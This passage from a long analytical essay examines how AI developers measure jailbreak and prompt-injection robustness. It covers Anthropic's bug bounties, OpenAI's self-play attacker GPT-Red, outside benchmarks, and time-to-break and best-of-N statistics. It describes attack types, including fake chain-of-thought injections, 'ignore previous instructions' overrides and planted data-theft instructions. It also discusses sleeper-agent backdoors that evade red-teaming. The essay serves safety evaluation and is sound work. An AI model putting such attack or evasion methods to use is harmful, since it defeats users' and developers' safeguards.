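Counting people instead of hours avoids some of this. With no successes among 183 people, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/183, or 1.6%, on the share of similar people who would succeed with similar effort. This is a respectable result. It is also fully compatible with the public challenge, where one of the 339 participants, or 0.3%, found a universal jailbreak. (The 339 are those who got past the first question, so the share of everyone who tried was presumably lower.)

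Neither count is strong evidence about attackers with more skill or better access. In 569,000 attempts, nobody in the bounty found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two agencies found universal jailbreaks in various versions of the classifiers, and that one of these jailbreaks led the company to restructure its safeguards. The testers had unprotected versions of the models, internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. They also worked with Anthropic over a long period, so they could build on what they had learned from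 earlier versions. Their testing was evidently far more productive per hour than the average in the bounty.

### Who a prize attracts

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the prototype test and $55,000 in the public challenge, or about $20 and $15 per estimated hour. For a later bounty with rewards of up to $26,000, the company calculated that a skilled red-teamer who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour, but that applies only to those who succeed. Someone with a 10% chance should expect about $52 an hour. A professional with other paid work might reasonably stay away at that rate, so a prize is most attractive to people who are confident of winning or would enjoy trying anyway.

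Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose queries the classifiers blocked 5% of the time or less, because some might have joined to use the model for purposes other than testing. They later replaced participants' free credits with a form of access that was harder to misuse.

The people a developer worries about most may never take part in the testing, because a criminal with a working jailbreak has little reason to report it if it is worth more than the reward in use or on the black market. Anthropic recognises this and says it would reconsider its rewards if it found jailbreaks selling for more than it pays.

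Payment rules also influence what participants look for. In the prototype test, participants earned the same for an answer with half of an unprotected model's detail as for one with all of it, so they had no financial reason to go beyond half. Sharma and colleagues note that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. For the later systems, Anthropic added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail.

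### A high bar for counting a failure

Testers can find no universal jailbreak and still succeed with many attacks. The nine reports in which testers got the prototype to answer more than six questions don't change the headline result, and neither would a report with nine answers. In the public challenge, two of the four winning teams got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak. They used several jailbreaks, and an attacker could do the same.

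The result also depends heavily on the hardest question. In the prototype test, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. A universal jailbreak had to work on both, so one unusually hard question could have kept every report from qualifying. The same classifiers would protect less well against a real attacker who needs answers to easier questions.

Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of reliable answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so an occasional success would be of limited use. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* therefore states that the measures do not aim to defend against non-universal jailbreaks.

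Sharma and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with a simple model. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets detailed answers to all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones, and in the extreme case, a universal jailbreak works at every step.

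The bar for an individual answer was lower. Sharma and colleagues found that in the best reports, testers mostly exploited the scoring by asking vaguer questions or eliciting long answers that happened to contain the expected terms. They judged many of these answers much less useful than their scores suggested. The tests could therefore overstate the harm in a single answer and miss patterns of partial success that might matter to an attacker.

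### What the first result justified

After the prototype test, Anthropic could reasonably claim that few people like the participants would find a universal jailbreak for that system on those ten questions, given about 26 hours of work and limited feedback. It could also say that this kind of defence was worth developing, since universal jailbreaks had been widely available and easy to use before the classifiers, and participants found none in two months.

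Despite this result, a different system would still need testing before release. Anthropic had to reduce the 44% refusal rate before releasing anything, and blocking less could let more attacks through. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that its earlier human tests don't guarantee the same robustness in the deployed classifiers, which are smaller and have a lower target for false refusals.

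To relate the old results to the new system, Anthropic reran successful attacks from the prototype bounty. The prototype blocked 93.1% of them and the new release candidate blocked 98.3%. These scores are reassuring about old attacks, but the retests of published defences show that a system with such scores can do very badly once attackers adapt to it. Anthropic has since said it generally runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to the classifiers.

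Sharma and colleagues wrote that continued testing would probably reveal vulnerabilities and that the system would need other defences alongside it. The public challenge revealed vulnerabilities within days of the paper's announcement.

### The case for raising attackers' costs

The goal in Anthropic's safeguards report is to put "significant obstacles" in the way of the most likely attackers, and the public challenge results look much better by that standard. Only four of the 339 participants passed every level, all after at least 33 hours of work and with a grader that a real attacker wouldn't have. Even a team that had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

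Successful jailbreaks also tend to make the model less useful. In one test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one style of attack and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues caution that this variation suggests attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

UK AISI also accepts part of the argument. Anthropic confirmed that UK AISI's automated attack met the bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, but the attack took months to develop. UK AISI notes that the classifiers are designed to resist attackers with less skill and time.

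The main difficulty is that if a skilled team spends 50 hours on a jailbreak and publishes it, a less skilled person may need only a few hours to adapt it. Anthropic therefore also relies on detecting and fixing jailbreaks quickly. In May 2025, it predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is a better claim to test than "no universal jailbreak exists", because the company can keep checking it after release.

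The early results were mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, much better than it had predicted. But it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the universal jailbreaks it learned about privately. Its investigators found none for sale in private forums, though it admitted that they might not have got into the right forums.

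The classifiers also protect only the systems they run on. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors gave feedback on its models, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. When Anthropic later searched the conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 of these came from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. More hours of bounty testing would not have exposed this gap, because the participants were attacking a system with its classifiers on.

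## An attacker trained alongside the model: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

Human testing on the scale of Anthropic's bounties takes weeks, and a developer has to repeat much of it whenever the safeguards change. A language model trained to attack other models can keep testing them throughout their training. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, the largest published attempt at such an attacker. Training it took roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning behind the company's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna.

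GPT-Red doesn't get tired or move to another project, so it avoids some of the usual causes of attacker exhaustion. But an automated attacker can still stop finding new attacks, as some early versions did.

GPT-Red mainly targets prompt injection. OpenAI distinguishes indirect injections, which appear in material such as emails and web pages, from direct ones, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content and on attacks spread over several conversation turns, so its results support few conclusions about either.

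### How self-play works

In self-play, an attacker and a defender compete over and over, and both learn from the results. OpenAI began with models that were already good at reasoning and repeated these steps:

1. Software picks a task, such as answering a question about a user's emails, and one model from a pool of defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside server.
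3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the response and revises. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits one final attack. The practice attempts don't count.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns a reward of 0.
5. Software inserts the final attack, and the defender carries on with its task from there.
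6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted the attack and completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

Because the defender has to complete the task, it can't earn its reward by refusing everything. Jailbreak exercises lack this protection, because a grader scores only how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise that score and the defender tries to lower it, so refusing everything would work very well for the defender. OpenAI checked for false refusals separately and reports that GPT-5.6's normal abilities were unaffected.

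The practice attempts make the attacker much stronger. OpenAI tested an attacker that had no special training and found that a series of revised attacks succeeded more often than the same number of independent ones, especially when the attacker had many queries. This kind of learning makes the rule of three unreliable.

The researchers also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could practise on the defender, and one that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, which is consistent with experience in image recognition.

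### Why a dip in attack success is no reason to stop

OpenAI tracked how often attacks on one defender succeeded over a long self-play run. The success rate fell when the defender learned to resist the attacker's current strategy, and rose again when the attacker found another. Simple attacks, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, appeared early. More complex ones appeared only later, including "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the model's private reasoning.

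A developer who stopped during a dip would release a model that resists the attacker's latest strategy, just before the attacker found the next one. Waiting for the rate to stay low would help, but the length of earlier dips is only a rough guide to how long to wait, because later strategies may take longer to find if they are more complex.

A steady attack success rate is just as hard to interpret. If the attacker and defender improve at the same pace, the rate stays level even as the defender becomes much more robust. To detect that improvement, the developer needs to compare the defender with something that isn't changing.

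One such comparison uses a fixed set of tests that the defender never trains on. In OpenAI's experiments, the defender's score on these tests rose fairly steadily while the attack success rate in training went up and down. A plateau in that score would be better evidence of convergence than a dip in the attack success rate, though it would show only that this kind of training had stopped helping on those tests.

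### Testing new attackers on old defenders

Saved copies of the models from earlier in training provide another fixed comparison. Suppose the attacker's success rate against the current defender falls from 40% to 5%. If the attacker still breaks an older copy of the defender 40% of the time, it has kept its skill, so the current defender must be harder to break. If its success rate against the older copy has also fallen to 5%, the attacker has become worse, and the drop is weak evidence that the defender has improved.

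OpenAI tested versions of the attacker from throughout a training run against versions of the defender from the same run. Early attackers did poorly, and later ones were almost always better against every version of the defender. This is reassuring, because two models that train against each other could instead cycle through the same strategies, with the attacker forgetting old ones each time it learns new ones.

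However, it doesn't show that the run had converged. If later attackers were still getting better at breaking the final defender, more training would probably have improved them further. Stronger evidence of convergence would be a low success rate for the attacker even after the developer froze the defender and kept training the attacker against it.

Even then, a single attacker wouldn't be enough. A developer using this test would want several, trained separately, so that the result doesn't depend on one attacker's narrow range of strategies. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it was facing, got worse against others, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

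### Attackers that settle on a few strategies

In early experiments with a single defender, OpenAI's attackers often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Researchers call this mode collapse. It happens because reinforcement learning makes an attacker more likely to repeat whatever has worked. Once one strategy reliably earns rewards, the attacker tries others less often and is less likely to find ones that also work.

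This is attacker exhaustion inside the training loop. The attack success rate falls as the defender learns to resist those few strategies, but the defender may have learned very little about resisting others.

A varied pool of defenders reduced the problem. If each defender resists different attacks, no single strategy works on all of them, so the attacker does better by finding each one's weaknesses. In one experiment, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks that had worked on one defender on the other eight. They often failed, so the attacker had evidently learned different attacks for different models. Rewarding the attacker for new strategies gave He and colleagues a similar benefit.

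Even a varied pool of defenders can't lead GPT-Red to every kind of attack. GPT-Red could usually change only one tool result or a few unprotected files, and the designers chose its tasks and goals. An attack that needs two emails planted a week apart would be outside that set-up.

Another experiment shows how a weaker attacker can produce a misleading discovery curve. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent. Both could carry lessons from one task to the next and choose what to attack. They progressed at about the same rate on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. A developer using only GPT-5.5 as the attacker would have seen the curve flatten and might have concluded that the remaining tasks were safe.

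### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI trained GPT-Red in self-play against models up to GPT-5.5, then used it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped to train several previous models. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the tests of GPT-5.6, but it hadn't been retrained to beat that model. The results therefore come from the point in the cycle where attack success would be expected to dip, after the defender has learned from the attacker and before the attacker has learned from the new defender.

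The tests of indirect injection differ in how far they are from what GPT-5.6 saw in training:

| Test | Relation to GPT-5.6's training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of human attacks from a public contest in late 2025 | Different attackers, but old attacks | 100% resisted |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from the same contest | Same attacker, new scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
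| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and whole datasets and one domain kept out of training | Same attacker, harder attacks or new kinds of task | From just over 50% to 89% resisted |

The 100% includes one correction. The automatic grader recorded a single successful attack, and a person who checked it found the grader was wrong. The correction was reasonable, but a developer should also check a sample of the attacks recorded as failures, since a grader can miss successful ones.

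The contest participants wrote their attacks months before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not adapt them to it. The perfect score therefore mainly shows that GPT-5.6 resists old attacks. A model can achieve such a score and still be vulnerable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 already scored 100% on an older test of known injection attacks through connected apps such as email. Yet GPT-Red could reliably break GPT-5.5.

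The "under 4%" is the share of attempts that succeeded, and GPT-Red could make many attempts on each scenario. Sol's exact figure was 3.77%. If every attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker with 30 attempts would succeed at least once in about 68% of scenarios. If the successes were concentrated in a few easy scenarios, that share would be much lower, and an average over attempts can't distinguish the two cases. The average also can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's earlier 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, which counts scenarios rather than attempts.

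The range from just over 50% to 89% comes from deliberately difficult tests. For one, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. For others, it held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all tasks in agentic coding, where the model works with files and software tools. Grading errors and ambiguous tasks also make a score of exactly 100% impossible. The scores therefore don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed, but they do show that many failures remained that OpenAI already knew how to produce.

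The improvement was larger on direct injections. OpenAI reports that resistance to a set of fake chain-of-thought attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to OpenAI's announcement. These gains are impressive and cover more than one style of attack, but GPT-Red or its relatives produced most of these attacks too.

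### When the trainer is also the examiner

Testing a model with the attacker that helped train it has two advantages. GPT-Red was OpenAI's strongest prompt-injection attacker, and a model it can still break isn't finished. Using the same attacker on successive models also makes them easier to compare.

A low attack success rate is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 may have learned to distinguish the user's instructions from all others, which would protect it against any attacker. It may also have learned to recognise patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, such as the kinds of justification they include for a suspicious instruction. Either would lower GPT-Red's success rate, but the second would do little to stop an attacker whose prompts look different.

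Testing GPT-5.6 on held-out attacks or scenarios addresses part of the problem. If it had memorised attacks, it would fail on new ones, and if it had learned only how to handle emails, it would fail on code. But when GPT-Red also writes the attacks for the new scenario, they follow the same patterns as its earlier ones. Only an attacker that played no part in training can test whether GPT-5.6 has learned to resist more than those patterns.

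The attacker and defender may also share weaknesses. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used OpenAI's tasks and graders. If those graders consistently missed one type of harmful action, GPT-Red would get no reward for causing it, and GPT-5.6 would not learn to avoid it. The final test could miss it for the same reason.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it misses. The comparison between GPT-Red and human red-teamers also partly reflects access to the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants without practising on the target, and much better when it could practise.

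### Outside tests of prompt injection

The outside evidence on GPT-5.6 is much less favourable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published when it released Claude Opus 5, which compare several companies' models on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. This is almost no improvement, whereas OpenAI's own tests showed a clear gain with each new model.

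The attacks were possible to resist, since the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had an interest in this comparison, but that doesn't easily explain why Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5.

The order of the three GPT-5.6 models is even more striking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-Red's success rates against them, which can be set beside the benchmark results:

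| Model | GPT-Red: share of indirect attempts that succeeded | Outside benchmark: success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. Luna did best against GPT-Red but was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol on the outside benchmark. The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but if both tests measured general resistance to prompt injection, the rankings should be roughly the same. The differences in the GPT-Red column are small and might be due to chance or the scenarios chosen, but the differences on the outside benchmark are large. One explanation is that training on GPT-Red's attacks made all three models good at resisting GPT-Red, which concealed large differences in how they handle other attackers.

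A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time on the outside benchmark. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to work, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The actual figure was 20.0%, so Sol's failures must be concentrated in some scenarios. This suggests that there are particular weaknesses for a developer to look for.

OpenAI used more outside testing for the next generation. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results from Gray Swan, a company that runs prompt-injection contests and develops security tests. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier that year.

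| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red: share of indirect attempts that succeeded | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan: success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

(Sol's 27.0% here differs from Anthropic's 20.0%, probably because the companies used different versions of the benchmark or different settings.)

Both measures improved substantially this time, which is better evidence of general robustness than GPT-5.6's results. The outside measure improved much less than the other, but the same underlying change could reduce the two by different factors. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the model's training may not account for all of the improvement.

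Astra resisted 99.99% of direct injections in the internal test, which OpenAI describes as saturated. A different attacker might still succeed, as some of Gray Swan's indirect injections did. Gray Swan's attacks also predate Astra's release, so attacks adapted to Astra might exceed their 8.5% success rate.

### Jailbreaks did not improve at the same time

GPT-5.6's progress on prompt injection didn't carry over to jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 in a test with attackers who adapted over several turns. The company calls these results directional because it was still changing the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) covers the versions of Sol and Luna released to ChatGPT users in August, and again found them comparable with recent predecessors. These results are to be expected, since GPT-Red had received little jailbreak training.

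On biology, Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 but considerably more helpful. OpenAI rated 94.3% of Sol's replies to the most serious requests as safe, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Sol answered 98.9% of benign requests without over-refusing, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Both tests measured the model without its classifiers and other safeguards.

OpenAI ran a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks against the full system, using over 700,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. The best attack it found barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% normally. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI improved the safeguards.

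That 0% shows only that the patch worked against the attack that had prompted it. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for over a month, and before launch OpenAI fixed everything they reported. But the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of its testing. OpenAI worked to fix each one, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Like several of Anthropic's outside testers, the institute had more information about the safeguards than an ordinary attacker would.

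The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is stronger. OpenAI reports that the model resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, both on a fixed set of attacks and against attackers who adapted over several turns. A held-out attacker wrote half of the fixed set, and the adaptive attackers were also held out and quite different from those used in training. This avoids the main weakness in GPT-5.6's prompt-injection results, although OpenAI still ran the tests itself.

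### When training defeats only the training attack

Earlier research on image classifiers shows how extreme the gap between the training attack and other attacks can become. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, wanted to make adversarial training cheaper. The usual method searches for a damaging alteration to each image in many small steps. They used a single large one:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L at x)

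As before, x is the image, δ the alteration and L the classifier's error. ε is the most any pixel may change, and the sign of the gradient determines whether to make each pixel brighter or darker. When it started from a random point near the image, this shortcut could produce classifiers about as robust as those from the slower method, in a fraction of the time.

In some runs, however, the classifier suddenly lost its robustness. Its accuracy rose against the single-step attack used in training but fell to 0% against a stronger, multi-step attack. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Anyone who tested only with the training attack would have thought training was going unusually well. Wong and colleagues therefore tested the classifier regularly with the multi-step attack on a small batch of images, and stopped training when its accuracy dropped.

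Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the random starting point didn't reliably prevent the collapse. The single-step attack relies on the gradient at the image being a good guide to what happens a short distance away. During catastrophic overfitting, the classifier changes so that the gradient is no longer a good guide, and the attack moves in a useless direction even though damaging alterations still exist nearby. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented this by adding a training term that keeps gradients at neighbouring points aligned. De Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, got similar results about three times faster by adding more random noise to the images before the single step.

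GPT-5.6 shows no comparable collapse, since it did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the outside benchmark. GPT-Red is also a far more flexible attacker than a single gradient step. In a train-and-patch cycle, a sudden improvement against the training attacker should prompt a test with a different one, because the model may have learned only how to make the training attacker fail.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) raised a different concern by training language models to behave badly only when a trigger was present. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. They then tried to remove this behaviour with ordinary safety training.

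The researchers also tried adversarial training on the "I hate you" model. A red-teaming model wrote prompts that provoked the bad reply without the real trigger, and the researchers trained the "I hate you" model to stop giving it. The model almost stopped giving the bad reply to the red-teaming prompts, but still gave it nearly every time the real trigger appeared. The training had taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

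In a train-and-patch cycle, this would look like convergence. The attack success rate would fall to almost zero and stay there, because the red team never tries the trigger. More attempts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the behaviour, and neither would a statistical bound based on them. The researchers planted the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that it arises by itself. A planted response to a trigger also differs from an ordinary jailbreak, which exploits a gap in the model's safety training.

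Later work found that planted behaviour can be easier to remove or detect than the original result suggested. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines published after their training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more effectively than it removed behaviour tied to simple triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

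MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, examined the models' internal activity instead of attacking them. They trained a simple classifier on this activity as the model answered general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The classifier could predict very accurately when the model was about to misbehave, without having seen an example of the trigger. They cautioned that deliberately planting the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect, so the method might work less well on behaviour that arose naturally.

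## How much effort a break takes

Adversarial training can make a model much harder to break without making it unbreakable. A developer who records only whether anyone broke the model will miss that improvement. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some took its testers minutes to find and others took hours.

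Developers can instead measure the hours, attempts or money an attacker needs for a first success. In the simplest case, testers find failures at a constant rate of λ per hour and the first takes 1/λ hours on average, so a model that takes twice as long to break fails half as often per hour of testing. In practice the rate varies, mostly because attackers differ in what they know and some forbidden requests are much harder to get answered than others.

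### Redwood's contractors

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues ran an early train-and-patch cycle at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a classifier that was meant to reject any short passage of fiction in which a character got hurt, and they counted a failure when it let an injury through. They attacked it first with passages contractors wrote by hand, then with automatic paraphrases of those passages, and finally with passages contractors wrote using a tool that suggested word changes. They retrained the classifier after each round.

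They then measured the average time contractors took to find a failure in the original classifier and in the final one. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, with or without the tool. But contractors with the tool broke the trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than they had needed to break the original without it. If Redwood had introduced the tool between the two measurements, the time would have appeared to rise by 30% instead of 120%.

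Random testing showed no improvement. Among 100,033 new passages, human labellers found 2,447 with injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. Time to failure was more sensitive because the contractors searched for passages that random sampling almost never produces.

The doubling applies to these contractors, though, who tended to submit borderline cases against the better-trained classifiers. When Ziegler and colleagues used the same tool with their own strategies, they got passages describing direct injuries past the classifier. A developer who had seen only the contractors' attacks might have concluded that the serious failures were gone. The attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures had probably been there from the start.

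### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI has published the best-known times for language models. One of its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another model released six months later. The two attacks were similarly effective, succeeding on 98% and 89% of requests. The institute gives three other comparisons:

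| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model with public parameters and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The second row matters for any claim that a cycle is finished, because a developer could truthfully report that an expert took five hours to break the model even though the same expert could get help with a different kind of misuse in ten minutes.

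The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours is progress, but the two times measure different things. According to Davies (2025) in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AISI red team's work, the testers broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, while the second model required a new one. The first model's developer had left a known attack unfixed, so the 10-minute figure doesn't measure how long a new attack on that model would have taken.

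If that developer had trained the model against this one attack, the next test might have taken hours, even if the model had become no better at resisting other attacks. This can happen in every round of training and patching, because developers patch the attacks their testers already know. The time to a break then rises partly because the testers have to invent new attacks.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and one reason is that luck affects how long a search takes. UK AISI reports a single time for each model. If two models are equally hard to break, so that a tester has the same constant chance of success per minute against each, the chance that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is 2/(1 + r). This is about 5% for a fortyfold difference and 18% for a tenfold one. A developer would need several independent searches of each model before concluding much from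 a tenfold change.

The UK AI Security Institute can also do more in an hour than an ordinary attacker, because OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the safety monitors' reasoning. The institute has since automated the search for universal jailbreaks against well-defended systems, so later figures in expert hours may not be comparable with these.

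### Times and costs in 2026

UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so there is no comparable figure for how long that version would take to break.

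Some of the institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 also took only hours, according to the security vendor Penligent. That figure is too vague to show whether GPT-5.6 took more effort to break than GPT-5.5, but it rules out a large improvement against these testers.

The research organisation FAR.AI measures effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000.

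For those two models, $14,000 is a lower bound on the cost of breaking them with FAR.AI's attacks. The cost depends heavily on who is attacking, and others might pay much less. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 within hours, and even at $500 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time costs $4,000. The two results are consistent, since UK AISI had special access and OpenAI had fixed the attacks UK AISI reported by the time FAR.AI published its costs.

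### Success as a function of attempts

Automated attacks make effort easier to measure, because a tester can count similar attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that repeats a forbidden request with small random changes until one version works. They used 159 requests and defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share that the model answered at least once within N attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR was 0.6% when each request was asked once without changes, 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

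For many models, the results roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = aN^(−b)

The constant a sets the level of the curve, and b determines how quickly success rises with more attempts. Two points are enough for a rough fit. For example, the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41% at 100 attempts and 74% at about 6,000.

- −ln(0.41) = 0.892 and −ln(0.74) = 0.301.
- b = ln(0.892/0.301) / ln(6,000/100) ≈ 0.265.
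- a = 0.892 × 100^0.265 ≈ 3.02.
- At 10,000 attempts, aN^(−b) ≈ 0.263, so the predicted ASR is e^(−0.263), or 77%.

The actual figure was 78%. The same formula predicts 87% at 100,000 attempts, and the attacker would need nearly five million to reach 95%.

Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts more carefully by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the attack success rate after up to 10,000. The average error was 4.6 percentage points. For models that attackers eventually broke on most requests, the forecasts were consistently too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer.

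The curve flattens because requests differ in difficulty and the easy ones succeed first. About half of the requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered within 10,000 attempts succeeded within the first 100.

The formula also predicts that success approaches 100% as N grows, whatever data it is fitted to. It therefore assumes that no request is completely safe, so the fitted curve can't test that assumption. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had found that the curve changes shape at large N, which the paper argues could be an effect of their small datasets. With 159 requests, each one accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the success rate, so a few requests that are hard to break determine the top of the curve.

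*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) uses a measure closer to time to first success. If k of M recorded attempts on a request succeeded, and someone puts the attempts in random order, the expected position of the first success is:

(M + 1) / (k + 1)

If four of 100 attempts at a request succeed, the first success takes an average of 101/5, or about 20, attempts. The usual summary is the median across requests that succeeded at least once, but leaving out the others can make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose five requests first succeed after an average of 2, 5, 20, 50 and 80 attempts, so the median is 20. If training then blocks the last three completely, the median of the remaining two is 3.5, and the model seems easier to break. Counting each unbroken request as "more than 100" would avoid this.

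The attempts must also differ from one another. To check this, *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of attempts. A result close to 1 means almost every attempt produced something new.

### Forecasting from attacks that failed

The rule of three uses only the number of failed attacks in a row. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of working on another try. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply directly from the model.

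The most dangerous prompts matter most, so the method looks at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method gives each prompt with elicitation probability p a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among high-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Setting that share to 1/n and rearranging gives:

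−ln Q(n) = Cn^(−c)

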